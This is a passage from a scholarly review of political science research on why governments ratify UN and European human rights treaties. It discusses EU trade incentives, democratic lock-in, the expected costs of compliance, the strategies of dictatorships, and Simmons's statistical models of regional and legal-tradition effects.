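The EU also puts human rights clauses in its agreements with other countries. Nielsen and Simmons cite research that found no case of the EU invoking such a clause because a state refused to ratify a human rights treaty. The EU probably never made ratification a serious condition, since many states stayed out of these treaties without losing anything. The clauses could also have gone unused because the threat always worked, but then those states would have ratified.

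### Whether the findings conflict

Nielsen and Simmons asked whether states that ratify are generally rewarded for it, while the EU uses GSP+ to make a specific offer to a few states. The scheme is also almost entirely outside their data. They counted negotiated trade agreements, but the EU grants GSP+ on its own authority. GSP+ began in 2005, two years before their trade data end, and has only eight beneficiaries today. Even if all eight had ratified purely for lower tariffs, an average across all ratifying states would hardly change.

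Pakistan's tariff exemptions are also worth more per person than Nielsen and Simmons's minimum meaningful reward, which is about 33 cents a year. NDTV puts the exemptions at roughly €732 million in a year, or nearly €3 for each of some 250 million people. European importers keep part of that, so Pakistan gains less, but its gain goes largely to exporters, who can lobby their government to protect it.

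Even a large, explicit reward does not always persuade a state to report on time. According to the GSP Hub, the report that Cabo Verde, another GSP+ beneficiary, owes the UN committee on racial discrimination has been overdue since 2006. Yet GSP+ saves €8.1 million a year more in tariffs on its exports than the standard scheme would, or about €16 for each of its roughly half a million people, which is quite large for a country of that size. Cabo Verde has kept GSP+ through successive EU monitoring rounds, so its government has little reason to think that missing another report would put those savings at risk, and p − q in the inequality above is close to zero.

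The European Commission notes that Bangladesh has ratified all 27 conventions and the newly added ones, even though, as one of the least developed countries, it gets duty-free access without having to ratify any. It may have had reasons other than trade access. It also expects to leave the least developed category and would then need GSP+ to keep most of its tariff savings, so it may have ratified with that in mind. The Commission estimates that moving to the standard scheme instead would cut those savings by about 80 per cent for the least developed countries as a group.

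A handful of cases, without a proper comparison group, suggest that a written condition and a large reward can get a state to ratify conventions, drop reservations and eventually send reports, provided the other party looks likely to enforce the condition. The European Union has eased the economic test for GSP+, mainly to let in countries that are leaving the least developed category. Researchers could compare newly eligible states with similar states that just miss qualifying. If the offer matters, the newly eligible states should ratify missing conventions and clear their reporting backlogs sooner than the others.

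### After the reward

Cooperation is likely to last longer if the stronger party can take the reward back. The EU loses most of its leverage over a country on the day that country joins. It can suspend a member's voting rights, but only after all the other governments agree that the member has seriously and persistently breached the EU's values. This supports Goodman and Jinks's advice that an organisation relying on rewards should admit only states that already meet its standards.

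GSP+ keeps the reward conditional, and the European Commission reports that all eight beneficiaries (Bolivia, Cabo Verde, Kyrgyzstan, Mongolia, Pakistan, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Uzbekistan) kept all 27 ratifications from 2023 to 2025 and entered no new reservations. It also found reports of torture, weak courts and limits on free expression in many of them. This is another case of decoupling, and it persists because ratifications and reservations are easy to check, and a government that keeps them in order gives the Commission less reason to begin a withdrawal that would hurt people on both sides. Garment workers would be among the first to suffer, since clothing makes up 59 per cent of all trade under the wider scheme, and European importers would pay more.

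The EU also wants these countries to cooperate on migration. From 2027, it can withdraw trade preferences from a country that persistently fails to take back its own nationals who are in the EU illegally. A government that does cooperate may reasonably expect the EU to be more patient about conditions in its prisons.

Some beneficiaries will soon lose the reward without having done anything wrong. The World Bank classed Mongolia as upper-middle-income in both 2024 and 2025, and a third consecutive year would disqualify it from the scheme. Cabo Verde entered the same category in 2025. If disqualified, Mongolia would still be bound by the treaties it has ratified but would have no tariff preference to protect. If it went on reporting to the treaty bodies as before, that would suggest the preference was not what kept it cooperating.

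## Domestic politics: binding successors, answering opponents, or promising cheaply

If Mongolia keeps reporting to the treaty bodies after losing its tariff preference, the reason may be domestic. Its leaders may want to bind their successors or satisfy an opposition party, or they may find the promise easy to keep. Political scientists have proposed all three motives for joining human rights treaties, but they disagree about which motives drive which governments.

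### The founding of the European system

The case for democratic lock-in begins with the European Convention on Human Rights. Moravcsik compares creating a human rights court with creating a domestic court or an independent central bank. Politicians in office may lose power, so they hand some decisions to a body that their successors can't easily control. But they lose discretion too, since foreign judges may strike down laws they like.

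A government should accept binding outside review if dV > S, where d is how much review lowers the chance that democracy collapses, V is the value the government places on avoiding collapse, and S is the value of the discretion it gives up. If V is 100 and S is 5, a shaky democracy that can cut its risk of collapse from 30 to 20 per cent gains 10 and should accept, while a settled democracy that can only cut its risk from 1 to 0.5 per cent gains 0.5 and should refuse. A dictator does not want to protect democracy, so his V is zero or negative and he should also refuse.

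Most of the negotiators of the European Convention on Human Rights expected enforcement to happen at home. A court in Strasbourg cannot stop a coup, but they expected its rulings to alert domestic courts, parliaments and voters. Pierre-Henri Teitgen, the convention's chief French advocate, asked whether Fascism would have triumphed in Italy if an international trial had followed the murder of the socialist politician Giacomo Matteotti.

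Moravcsik counted a government as a supporter of binding review only if, in the negotiations, it favored requiring every member both to accept the court's jurisdiction and to let individuals bring cases. He then sorted the governments by how long their countries had been continuously democratic. German occupation did not count as a break, but an undemocratic domestic regime such as Vichy did, which put France among the new democracies.

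| Democratic record by 1950 | Supported binding review | Opposed it or abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous since before 1920 | Belgium | Denmark, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| Continuous only since a date between 1920 and 1950 | Austria, France, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, West Germany | None |
| Not yet securely democratic | None | Greece, Turkey |

Belgium came to support binding review only late in the talks, and West Germany took part without a vote. If the seven supporters had been picked at random from these fifteen countries, they would include all six new democracies only about once in 700 tries. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because governments influence one another and Moravcsik drew up the categories himself. Other explanations fit the table badly, though. Colonial powers split, with France and Belgium supporting binding review and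 Britain and the Netherlands opposing it. Germany had invaded both supporters and opponents.

The categories measure how old a democracy was, which is only a rough guide to how much danger it was in. *Why Governments Cede Sovereignty* predicts separately that newly democratic governments and governments with weak democratic institutions should favour such courts. Ireland had been democratic since the 1920s, and it isn't obvious what threat Iceland feared. But even if both are counted as established democracies, all four remaining new democracies supported binding review, compared with three of the nine established ones.

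### Why Britain resisted

British ministers did not expect external review to find much wrong. The Foreign Office told the cabinet in 1950 that the convention matched existing law in all but a few trivial cases. But in private, ministers and officials complained that foreign judges would undermine Parliament and that communists and cranks would bring cases. Lord Jowitt, the lord chancellor, objected that British judges might no longer be able to jail litigants who threw eggs at them.

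France and Italy had sovereign parliaments too, and their politicians shared many of the British worries. But the French Communist Party had more voters than any other party in France and might have won power, whereas British extremists could at most file lawsuits. Moravcsik argues that because Britain had no domestic benefit to gain, small inconveniences were enough to decide its position.

Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, told his negotiators to veto compulsory individual petition even if Britain stood alone. Britain signed after getting both individual petition and the court's jurisdiction made optional. Moravcsik attributes the signature mainly to a wish to strengthen continental democracies against communism. A Foreign Office paper also called it "almost indefensible" to refuse a convention that nearly all the other members accepted, which resembles the embarrassment over the Genocide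 Convention. Acculturation may have helped to bring Britain in, though only on mild terms.

The British papers show why one government resisted binding review. Moravcsik relies on negotiating positions and public speeches to explain why other governments supported it, but politicians who simply believed in human rights might have given the same speeches about Fascism. He sees a similar pattern in the early talks on the ICCPR, where the United States and Britain sided with the Soviet Union, China and South Africa against compulsory enforcement. Simmons tested lock-in on a much wider set of countries and doubts that it extends far beyond postwar Europe.

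### What joining costs a government with a bad record

Lock-in cannot explain why so many dictatorships join human rights treaties. Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer (2008) report in *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation* that by 2002, 68 per cent of the world's most repressive states had ratified the torture convention and 86 per cent the ICCPR. Afghanistan and Colombia, where Hathaway says the state regularly used torture, ratified the torture convention in 1987, while Belgium and Iceland did not ratify it until the second half of the 1990s.

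In *Why Do Countries Commit to Human Rights Treaties?*, Hathaway (2007) argues that governments weigh the expected burden of joining, which depends on how far their conduct falls short of the treaty and how likely anyone is to make them change. Other states rarely enforce human rights treaties, so that likelihood depends mostly on domestic courts, legislatures and opposition groups. *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* builds a formal model on the same assumption.

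Suppose two governments have police who torture equally often. Ending torture would mean a loss of 100 for either government, counting prosecutions, retraining and the loss of forced confessions, and joining the torture convention would bring goodwill worth 10. In the first country, courts are independent, so the treaty has a 60 per cent chance of forcing the change. The expected loss from joining is 0.6 × 100 = 60, so the government stays out. In the second, judges obey the president and the chance is 5 per cent, so the expected loss is 5 and the government joins.

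Suppose instead that both governments had much better records and that full compliance would cost only 10. The expected cost falls to 6 for the government with strong courts and 0.5 for the other, and both join. A bad record therefore deters only the government with strong courts, so when both governments torture, the one that ratifies is the one less likely to stop.

The example assumes that both governments want to keep torturing. If the first government wanted to end torture and feared that its successors would bring it back, the 60 per cent chance of enforcement would be a reason to join. Moravcsik and Hathaway agree that domestic enforcement makes a treaty matter, but they are describing different governments.

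Hathaway tested her argument on more than 160 countries, using the same kind of event history analysis as Cole. Her main model of the torture convention covers 105 ratifications between 1984 and 2003. Torture is scored from 0 to 2 and democracy from 0 to 10. In the model, one extra point of torture makes the yearly rate of ratification 58% higher in a complete dictatorship, 3% higher at the midpoint of the democracy scale and 32% lower in a full democracy. The multiplier is 1.577 × 0.919ᴰ, where D is the democracy score.

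A full democracy with some torture ratifies at about two-thirds the rate of one with none. The estimate for dictatorships is significant only at the 10 per cent level, so it is safer to say that a bad record does not deter them than that it makes them more likely to ratify. Results for most of the other treaties and measures show a similar pattern, though Hathaway found no clear effect of unfair trials on ratification of the ICCPR.

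Hathaway also found that regimes no more than ten years old ratified the main treaties at two to four times the rate of older ones. Lock-in would predict this for new democracies, but she expected it of any new regime, because new rulers want to distance themselves from the old ones and attract aid and investment. Nielsen and Simmons found that ratification brought few such rewards, although new rulers may not have known that.

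If new regimes join treaties to bind their successors, they should be especially likely to accept complaints procedures. New regimes accepted the ICCPR's Optional Protocol at 2.6 to 4 times the usual rate. For the torture convention's complaints procedures, the estimates are lower, at 1.3 to 1.7 times the usual rate, and not statistically significant, but they are based on only about 40 acceptances.

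A new democracy that has inherited a brutal police force is the hardest case for a theory, because lock-in suggests that it should join quickly, while the expected burden of compliance should hold it back. Hathaway estimates that being a new democracy multiplies a state's rate of ratifying the torture convention by 2.24, and that having the highest torture score multiplies it by 0.46 (0.68 squared). Such a state therefore ratifies at about the same rate as an old democracy with no torture. However, her model assumes that the two effects multiply, and she did not test whether new democracies with bad records behave differently.

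She also found that states joined sooner when more of their region had joined, but the effect was no longer significant once she controlled for lasting differences between regions, so the cause may be shared history rather than acculturation.

### Dictatorships that allow opposition parties

If dictators risk almost nothing by joining, the expected-cost argument does not explain why only some of them join. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2010) note, for example, that Chad and Congo had joined the torture convention while Zimbabwe and Angola had not.

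Vreeland (2008), in *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, compared how often dictatorships entered the UN Convention Against Torture between 1985 and 1996. By one common measure of torture, no dictatorship without torture ratified it. Dictatorships with occasional torture ratified at a rate of 3.4 per cent a year, and those with frequent torture at 5.8 per cent. The pattern is weaker under a second measure, which codes similar reports differently.

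Vreeland's explanation is that opposition parties increase both torture and ratification. Where a dictator has banned all rival parties, people are often too frightened to resist, so the police torture fewer of them. If he allows some parties, more people test the limits of what he permits, and more are jailed and tortured. The same parties can press him for concessions, and joining the convention is one that requires little of him. In Chile, Augusto Pinochet legalised parties in 1987, signed the convention that year and ratified it the next.

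When Vreeland controlled for opposition parties and other factors, the link between torture and joining the treaty was no longer significant. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011) question this result in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, because the link survives when parties are the only control, and adding the other controls makes the estimate less precise but not much smaller. They also ask why an opposition party would push for a treaty that doesn't restrain the dictator. Perhaps the treaty restrains him a little, or might do so later, and the party has no better option.

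### Signing as a threat

Hollyer and Rosendorff propose that a dictator signs the torture convention to frighten his opponents. The convention requires members to prosecute or extradite suspected torturers found on their territory, so a leader who signs and goes on torturing has more to lose if he falls from power. Only a leader determined to hold on to power would take that risk in public, so his opponents expect him to fight and scale back their efforts. A leader who doesn't sign looks weaker, which encourages his opponents.

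Under the model, heavy torturers should sign more often and signatories should stay in power longer. Hollyer and Rosendorff tested this on 129 authoritarian regimes between 1985 and 1996, 74 of which never signed. Those that later signed scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on torture than those that never did. Signatories were also less likely to lose power than otherwise similar regimes, and there was some evidence that opposition activity and torture fell after they signed.

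The theory predicts longer survival, but so do other explanations. A dictator with a weak opposition may sign because he never expects to face a court, and he would probably have stayed in power anyway. The study's controls could miss such a selection effect. The theory also holds only if dictators in the 1980s took the risk of prosecution abroad seriously. British police arrested Pinochet in London only in 1998, after the period the study covers, and earlier signatories had seen nothing like it.

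### Repression without restraint

Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer argue, by contrast, that repressive rulers risk little by joining human rights treaties. In their account, these rulers join because the treaties bring legitimacy and states have learned that violations rarely lead to punishment. This explanation is close to acculturation, except that they expect the risk of ratifying to depend on domestic politics. A ruler who controls his courts and legislature can ratify without worrying that anyone at home will hold him to the treaty.

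Two of their cases illustrate the argument. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali took power in Tunisia in 1987, promised to respect human rights and ratified the torture convention the next year. Foreign criticism died down, and he stepped up repression in the 1990s. In Malaysia, Mahathir Mohamad's government also jailed opponents but had to win elections. It ratified only two of the seven main UN human rights treaties, and observers thought it feared that ratifying more would give the opposition a new way to challenge it.

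Hafner-Burton and colleagues ran their statistical test on 2,591 annual observations of countries from 1976 to 2002. They combined scores for repression with a seven-point scale of how far legislatures, courts, ruling parties or other groups constrained the executive. The table gives the probabilities their models predict for an otherwise average country.

| Outcome and human rights record | Few constraints on the ruler | Many constraints on the ruler |
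|---|---|---|
| At least one treaty: good record | 91.6% | 99.5% |
| At least one treaty: moderate repression | 92.6% | 95.9% |
| At least one treaty: extreme repression | 93.4% | 72.9% |
| Exactly six treaties: good record | 3.3% | 27.4% |
| Exactly six treaties: moderate repression | 6.6% | 14.0% |
| Exactly six treaties: extreme repression | 12.8% | 6.5% |

Constraints are associated with more treaties in states with good or middling records and with fewer in the most repressive states. Hafner-Burton and colleagues had expected constraints to deter moderate repressors as well, so the results support only part of their argument.

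Their method also has a weakness, because they counted every treaty a state belonged to in a given year, regardless of who had ratified it. Tunisia had ratified four of the seven before Ben Ali took over, so they counted those inherited commitments much as if he had chosen them. Hathaway avoids this problem by measuring whether a state joins in a particular year, which is closer to a decision by the government of the day.

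### Democratising states and costly institutions

If states give up little by joining most UN human rights treaties, lock-in should show up mainly where review has some force. Hafner-Burton, Mansfield and Pevehouse (2013), in *Human Rights Institutions, Sovereignty Costs and Democratization*, tested this on UN treaties and international organisations that deal with human rights. They rated each by its "sovereignty costs", the control over policy that a member gives up.

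An institution scores higher if its rules are precise and firmly binding and if an outside body handles monitoring or enforcement. The Council of Europe, for instance, relies on a detailed convention, while the League of Arab States promises to uphold human rights but says little about which rights or treaties it means. Strict entry conditions and regular reports on members' conduct also raise the score.

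Democratizing states were more likely than stable democracies or stable autocracies to join institutions that tightly constrain governments. All three groups readily joined the weaker ones. This helps to reconcile Moravcsik's European evidence with the many dictatorships in the UN treaties, because a court that can order a government to change its laws is much more useful for binding successors than a committee that asks for overdue reports.

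The pattern does not show why the democratising states joined. Hafner-Burton, Mansfield and Pevehouse suggest that some wanted to bind their successors, some wanted to convince citizens and investors that reform was real, and some responded to offers from established democracies, such as a path to EU membership. All three motives would lead to the same choices, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not observe the motives directly. Distinguishing the wish to bind successors from the response to outside offers would require cases in which a new democracy accepted review that constrained it without such an offer.

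### Where the accounts conflict

Accepting review to bind successors and accepting it because the promise has few consequences are compatible explanations, since they describe different governments and mostly different kinds of review. The disagreement over dictatorships is harder to resolve. Vreeland links joining treaties to opposition parties that can press the ruler, while Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer link it to rulers who face no pressure from anyone. Malaysia had opposition parties but stayed out of the torture convention, whereas Chile ratified it after new parties appeared.

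Part of the conflict comes from what the researchers measured. The 2008 study's scale of constraints correlates at 0.93 with a scale of democracy, so its heavily constrained repressors are largely elected governments. Their reluctance fits Hathaway's finding about democracies with bad records but is little evidence about dictatorships with and without parties. *Divergent Incentives for Dictators* separates two institutions within dictatorships. An opposition party gives the ruler a reason to join the torture convention, while effective courts give him a reason to stay out because they might enforce it.

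Hollyer and Rosendorff's theory is harder to combine with the others. It requires signing to have bad consequences for a dictator who tortures, which is incompatible with the cheap-promise account. Both could be partly right if signing has no consequences for him while he is in office and severe ones afterwards, but then his choice depends on how likely he thinks he is to fall.

Vreeland treats signing the convention as a concession to the opposition, while Hollyer and Rosendorff treat it as a threat. A drop in protest after signing would not show which reading is right, because opponents might have gone quiet out of satisfaction or fear. Records of what opposition parties asked for beforehand would be more useful. If they had campaigned for the convention and welcomed the signature, it is hard to see how the government could have meant it as a threat.

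## A statistical test of the rival accounts on the UN human rights treaties

Most of the studies described so far test one or two accounts, each on its own choice of treaties and years. In *Why Commit?*, a working paper from the early 2000s, Simmons put measures of socialisation, outside pressure and lock-in into the same statistical model. She tested whether Moravcsik's explanation of the European court also held for the UN treaties and found little sign that it did. States tended to commit about as deeply as others in their region. Simmons took this as evidence of socialisation, but she later changed her mind about the reason for this pattern.

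### Scoring a state's commitment

On Simmons's scale for the ICCPR, a state scores 0 if it has done nothing, 1 if it has signed and 2 if it has ratified or acceded. It can then earn four more points, one each for signing the Optional Protocol on individual complaints, ratifying that protocol, making the Article 41 declaration and ratifying the Second Optional Protocol, which abolishes the death penalty. In 1990, only Sweden had accepted every commitment. By 2000, Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Ecuador, Finland, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway had done the same.

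The scale measures more than willingness to face review. Abolishing the death penalty is a promise about conduct, and the Article 41 declaration only exposes a state to complaints that other governments never bring. A state may score 4 either by ratifying the Covenant and accepting individual complaints or by making the declaration and abolishing the death penalty. Reservations don't affect the score, so a state that exempts itself from half the treaty can still score 2.

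Western Europe had the highest average in 2000, at 4.78, followed by Eastern Europe at 3.25 and the Americas at 2.76. The Middle East and North Africa averaged 1.61, and most states there had ratified without accepting anything optional. East Asia and the Pacific had the lowest average, 1.16, even with Australia and New Zealand included.

### The model and its measures

The data contain one observation per state per year from 1976, when the ICCPR took effect, to 2000. Simmons used an ordered probit, a method for outcomes that have an order but no fixed distance between steps. It assumes that each government has some underlying willingness to commit, which depends on its circumstances and on chance, and that the government reaches the next score when its willingness passes a threshold. The probability that a state is above threshold k is

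Φ(βx − τₖ),

where x stands for the state's characteristics, β for their estimated effects and τₖ for the height of the threshold. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. When βx equals τₖ, the probability is 50 per cent. A change that adds 0.387 to βx raises it to Φ(0.387), or 65 per cent. The same change would take a state from 10 per cent to only 19 per cent.

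Simmons used the average commitment score of each state's region in each year to measure socialisation by other states. She also counted Amnesty International groups worldwide as a rough indicator of pressure from campaigners. She used four measures of coercive pressure and inducement: the size of the economy, income per head, aid as a share of the economy and borrowing from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). If powerful states push others into treaties, poor and dependent states should commit most.

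Lock-in is harder to measure because it depends on fear of a relapse into dictatorship. Simmons tried three approaches: sorting democracies by how long they had been stable, measuring how volatile a country's democracy score had been since 1945, and measuring how much that score had improved over the previous five years.

Simmons also included the country's main religion, its past record on civil and political rights, and whether the chief executive's party was on the left. She separately identified countries whose law derives from Britain's. Moravcsik had treated British objections to the European court as peculiar to Britain, but Simmons suspected that they came from the common law, in which judges develop much of the law through their decisions.

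### Results for the ICCPR

The main model covers 2,510 country-years. The table converts its coefficients into probabilities for a state that would otherwise have a 50 per cent chance of being above a threshold. The last column gives 95 per cent confidence intervals based on Simmons's standard errors. The democracy rows compare each group with non-democracies.

| Factor | Coefficient | 50% becomes | 95% interval |
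|---|---|---|---|
| Regional average one point higher | 0.387 | 65% | 55–74% |
| Left government | 0.522 | 70% | 60–79% |
| British legal heritage | −0.856 | 20% | 10–32% |
| Democratic since the First World War | 1.39 | 92% | 80–97% |
| Democratic since the Second World War or independence | 0.594 | 72% | 56–85% |
| Democratic now, but not throughout that period | 0.378 | 65% | 47–80% |
| Rights record five points worse on a 14-point scale | 0.035 | 51% | 49–53% |

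A one-point difference in a regional average is large, roughly the gap in 2000 between Eastern Europe and eastern and southern Africa. British legal heritage had a bigger effect than a difference of that size, and the effect remained when Simmons controlled for religion.

National wealth, aid and IMF borrowing had no statistically significant effect in any version of the model, and Simmons left them out of her final tables. Military governments were no different from civilian ones either. Cole, by contrast, reported that his analysis of the two Covenants partly supported realism, which explains such commitments by state power.

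Past rights practice made no clear difference, which seems to count against the idea that states join treaties they already comply with. But the model also controls for democracy, and democracy and civil rights scores measure much the same thing. A country's record could therefore matter a good deal without showing a separate effect in the model.

Simmons then looked only at states that had already ratified or acceded. Large countries that had taken part in the original process and signed the treaty were much more willing than others to accept optional commitments. She attributes this to their influence over the drafting, but it could equally reflect early enthusiasm for the treaty. Also, countries that were still colonies during the negotiations had no chance to take part.

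In this smaller group, the coefficient for British heritage shrank to −0.137 and was no longer significant, while the regional coefficient barely changed. Common law seems to matter more for whether a country joins than for how far it commits after joining. The basic ordered probit could not have shown this difference, because it assumes that each factor has the same effect at every threshold.

### The weak case for lock-in

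The lock-in account predicts that unstable democracies will commit more deeply than settled ones. Simmons found the opposite in the main model, where the coefficient for the oldest democracies was nearly four times that for unstable ones. A recent improvement in democracy had almost no effect, with a coefficient of 0.002.

Simmons's coefficients suggest that greater volatility goes with less commitment even among highly democratic countries, although she reads the volatility results as weak support for lock-in. Volatility has a coefficient of −0.124, and high democracy adds 0.010 to it, giving −0.114. Neither coefficient is statistically significant.

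Her test is somewhat unfair to Moravcsik's theory, however. A country that fell below the democratic threshold once in the 1950s still counts as unstable in 2000, when its leaders may not have feared a relapse. Moravcsik was also explaining support for a binding court, not for UN committees.

Simmons repeated the main model for five other UN treaties, on economic and social rights, racial discrimination, women, children and torture. The lock-in account had its strongest support on the torture convention, where the coefficient was 0.657 for unstable democracies and 0.551 for the oldest democracies. These coefficients would raise a starting chance of 50 per cent to 74 and 71 per cent respectively, a difference far too small to decide between the rival accounts. For the other four treaties, unstable democracies did not differ significantly from non-democracies.

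The regional average predicted commitment to all five treaties. Left governments made deeper commitments to every treaty except the one on children. Countries with British legal heritage made weaker commitments to all five, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

Some of these regional results look inflated. Simmons reports the same 2,510 observations for every treaty, although the torture convention dates from 1984 and the children's convention from 1989. The data apparently include years before the treaties existed, when every state and every region scored zero. A model can predict those zeros even if no state influences another. This may explain why the children's convention has one of the largest regional coefficients, at 1.81, and why its model fits much better than the others.

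### What the regional average may be measuring

The ICCPR result avoids that problem because the data begin when the treaty took effect, but it has others. Simmons does not say whether she excluded a state's own score from its regional average. If she included it, part of the correlation is automatic. A state that goes from 0 to 6 raises the average of a twenty-state region by 0.3 and that of an eight-state region by 0.75, even if no neighbour reacts.

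She also mentions no time lag. If Norway and Denmark influence each other, a correlation between their scores in the same year cannot show which country moved first or how strongly each influenced the other.

Neighbouring states may commit to a similar degree because they have similar histories. Simmons argues that her controls make this unlikely, but they don't cover everything that Western European states have in common, such as long experience of a regional human rights court. She also does not control for lasting differences between regions. When Hathaway did, the regional effect in her results faded.

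The results are also less certain than one might expect from 2,510 observations. A state that ratified in 1980 and did nothing more appears in the data twenty more times with the same score. Simmons adjusts her standard errors for repeated observations of the same country, but every state in a region also has the same regional average in a given year. With eight regions and 25 years, that average takes at most 200 different values, and events such as the fall of communism affected many states at once.

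The regional effect weakened in one version of the model. When Simmons measured lock-in by volatility, the regional coefficient fell to 0.252, with a standard error of 0.172, and was no longer statistically significant. That version had only 1,850 observations, so the change may be due to the smaller sample. Even so, the inconsistency makes the regional effect less certain than the effect of left government, which was highly significant in every version.

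Simmons goes too far when she concludes that outside influence came through persuasion and not pressure. She acknowledges that her data cannot show whether governments were convinced or were protecting their reputations, and it would count as persuasion only if they were convinced.

The evidence against pressure is also weak because the amount of aid a country receives is a poor measure of whether a donor threatened to withdraw it. If few donors made ratification a condition of aid, as Nielsen and Simmons (2014) suggest, we would expect a null result, and it doesn't show that a serious condition would fail.

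### Sincere and strategic ratifiers

Simmons (2009), in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, re-examined the question using event history analysis, as Cole and Hathaway did, so a single decision was no longer counted again each year. She also explained the regional pattern differently.

In the book, most governments that ratify are sincere, meaning that they like the treaty and expect to keep it. Some governments also like it but stay out because their institutions make joining difficult. Others ratify strategically, mainly to avoid criticism, and hope that nobody will hold them to their promise. If campaigners can put only a fixed amount of effort into pressing holdouts, one of five holdouts will receive ten times as much attention as one of fifty. Each neighbour that joins therefore gives the remaining governments more reason to follow, even if none of them has changed its mind about the treaty.

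The new results support a regional effect on the ratification of some treaties. For the ICCPR, the torture convention and the children's convention, a state's yearly rate of ratification rose by about 1 per cent for each percentage point increase in the share of states in its region that had ratified. An increase in that share from 20 to 60 per cent would raise the rate by roughly half (1.01⁴⁰ ≈ 1.49). There was no sign of an effect for the treaties on economic and social rights or racial discrimination.

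Simmons asked where and when the regional effect was strongest in order to distinguish sincere from strategic imitation. Genuine conversion should be more likely in regions with similar rights practices, frequent cooperation on human rights and a free press, and it should grow with time. Insincere ratification should be easiest where little information is available and become less attractive as others learn what the government is really doing.

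The results mostly favoured the strategic explanation. Regional ratifications had the most influence on whether states joined the ICCPR and the torture convention where neighbours' rights practices differed widely. For all six treaties, this influence was weaker in regions that had produced more human rights agreements. Before 1990, each additional percentage point of regional ratification raised the rate of joining the ICCPR by 1.7 per cent, but after that the effect disappeared or reversed. Simmons also found that dictators tended to ratify most of the treaties late in their time in office, when the consequences were more likely to fall on someone else.

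The fading effect may also be due to selection. Governments that were easy to influence probably joined early, leaving a stubborn group of holdouts after 1990. Most of their neighbours had joined by then, so the data would show high regional ratification alongside continued refusal. Regional influence could therefore seem to vanish even if it had not weakened for the states open to it.

In these tests, Simmons uses "socialisation" to mean that governments come to accept a norm, which Goodman and Jinks call persuasion. Joining to avoid standing out is close to what Goodman and Jinks call acculturation, though in Simmons's account governments weigh the consequences of criticism more deliberately. The weaker effect in regions with more human rights agreements counts against both mechanisms, since each should grow stronger with contact.

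The book also conflicts with Cole's finding that states do not follow their peers into accepting individual complaints. For the ICCPR's Optional Protocol, Simmons estimates that a rise of ten percentage points in the share of a region's states that have joined raises the yearly rate of joining by about 20 per cent. The two studies group countries differently and use different years and controls, so it is hard to tell which estimate is more accurate. But Cole's result is no longer enough to claim firmly that states stop imitating their peers when review becomes intrusive.

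### New democracies, left governments and the common law

The table shows how quickly three groups joined each treaty or accepted its procedure for individual complaints. The democracy columns give multiples of the rate for non-democracies, and the last column compares common law countries with all others. "N.s." marks results not significant at the 10 per cent level.

| Commitment | Democratic since First World War | New democracies | Common law countries |
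|---|---|---|---|
| ICCPR | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.33 |
| Economic and social rights | 3.1 | 2.7 | 0.34 |
| Racial discrimination | 2.8 | 2.6 | n.s. |
| Torture convention | 0.5 (n.s.) | 1.3 (n.s.) | 0.40 |
| Women's convention | 0.7 (n.s.) | 1.6 | 0.51 |
| Children's convention | 1.2 (n.s.) | 1.5 | 0.51 |
| Complaints: ICCPR | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.51 |
| Complaints: racial discrimination | 6.3 | 1.9 (n.s.) | 0.12 |
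| Complaints: torture | 3.0 (n.s.) | 4.9 | 0.46 |
| Complaints: women | 3.0 (n.s.) | 2.3 | 0.62 (n.s.) |

Lock-in again looks most plausible for torture. New democracies accepted the torture convention's complaints procedure at almost five times the rate of non-democracies. But only 35 states in the analysis had accepted it, and the estimates for old and new democracies are too imprecise to rank with confidence. The oldest democracies had the highest acceptance rate for complaints about racial discrimination.

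Goodliffe and Hawkins (2006), in *Explaining Commitment*, had already studied the torture convention, focusing on the burdens of joining, including having to change policy. Simmons acknowledges that they found no lock-in effect with a differently specified model. So the best case for lock-in among the UN treaties depends partly on the model's specification.

The working paper's scale had combined ratifying the ICCPR with accepting its complaints procedure. When the two decisions were separated, left governments did not ratify significantly faster than others, but they accepted the complaints procedure at about twice the rate. They also joined the treaty on economic and social rights about 75 per cent faster, as one might expect from parties that campaign for such rights. The figure for the treaty on racial discrimination is similar, but it measures the effect of socialist systems rather than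 left-wing parties, because data on parties began too late.

Simmons had considered whether left governments might be making commitments to bind their conservative successors. She doubted it, because the deepest commitments came from Scandinavia, where the left had held power for long periods. Conviction is a simpler explanation for the Scandinavian commitments.

The book explains why a common law country's government might stay out of a treaty whose aims it supports. Judges and lawyers trained on precedent have to fit a foreign text into rules that developed case by case. The judges are also fairly independent, so the government cannot easily predict how they will read the treaty, and their readings are hard to undo once they become precedents. Australia's attorney general, Michael Duffy, made a similar argument in 1992 when he explained his country's long delay over the ICCPR. He thought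 it "important that governments assume burdens that are known".

This resembles Hathaway's argument that treaties burden governments more where domestic institutions enforce them, but the link to common law faces an objection. In a study of ratification of the torture convention, Sandholtz distinguishes countries where ratified treaties automatically become domestic law from those where parliament must first pass legislation. Most common law countries are in the second group. Their governments can ratify a treaty and still decide how much of it the courts may apply, which should make them less wary of joining.

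Simmons reports that the effect of common law remained after controlling for colonial history, parliamentary government and ratification procedures, which makes it less likely that a shared British colonial past alone explains it. Common law countries also entered more reservations than otherwise similar states. This further supports her argument, because governments worried about what their judges might do with a treaty would be expected to enter more of them.

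Reservations are a poor guide to a government's convictions. Burundi, Cambodia and Uzbekistan joined all six treaties without entering any. Richer countries and those with a strong rule of law entered more, probably because they had lawyers to check each article and expected the treaty to matter in court. Under the persuasion account, convinced governments should enter few reservations, but a government that intends to ignore a treaty also has little reason to enter any. Governments also tended to copy reservations from others in their region, including those that made a treaty harder to enforce.

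### Later evidence

The book's measures of dependence supported the coercion account no more than the working paper's had. States borrowing from the IMF joined the ICCPR at less than half the rate of other states, the opposite of what one would expect if lenders were pressing them to join.

Lupu (2016), in *Why Do States Join Some Universal Treaties but Not Others?*, gives economic interests a larger role. He mapped states' preferences from their decisions on treaties across many policy areas and found that trade was the clearest and most consistent predictor. His map covers much more than human rights, so it does not directly contradict Simmons, but it suggests that a null result for aid and national income does not rule out economic motives.

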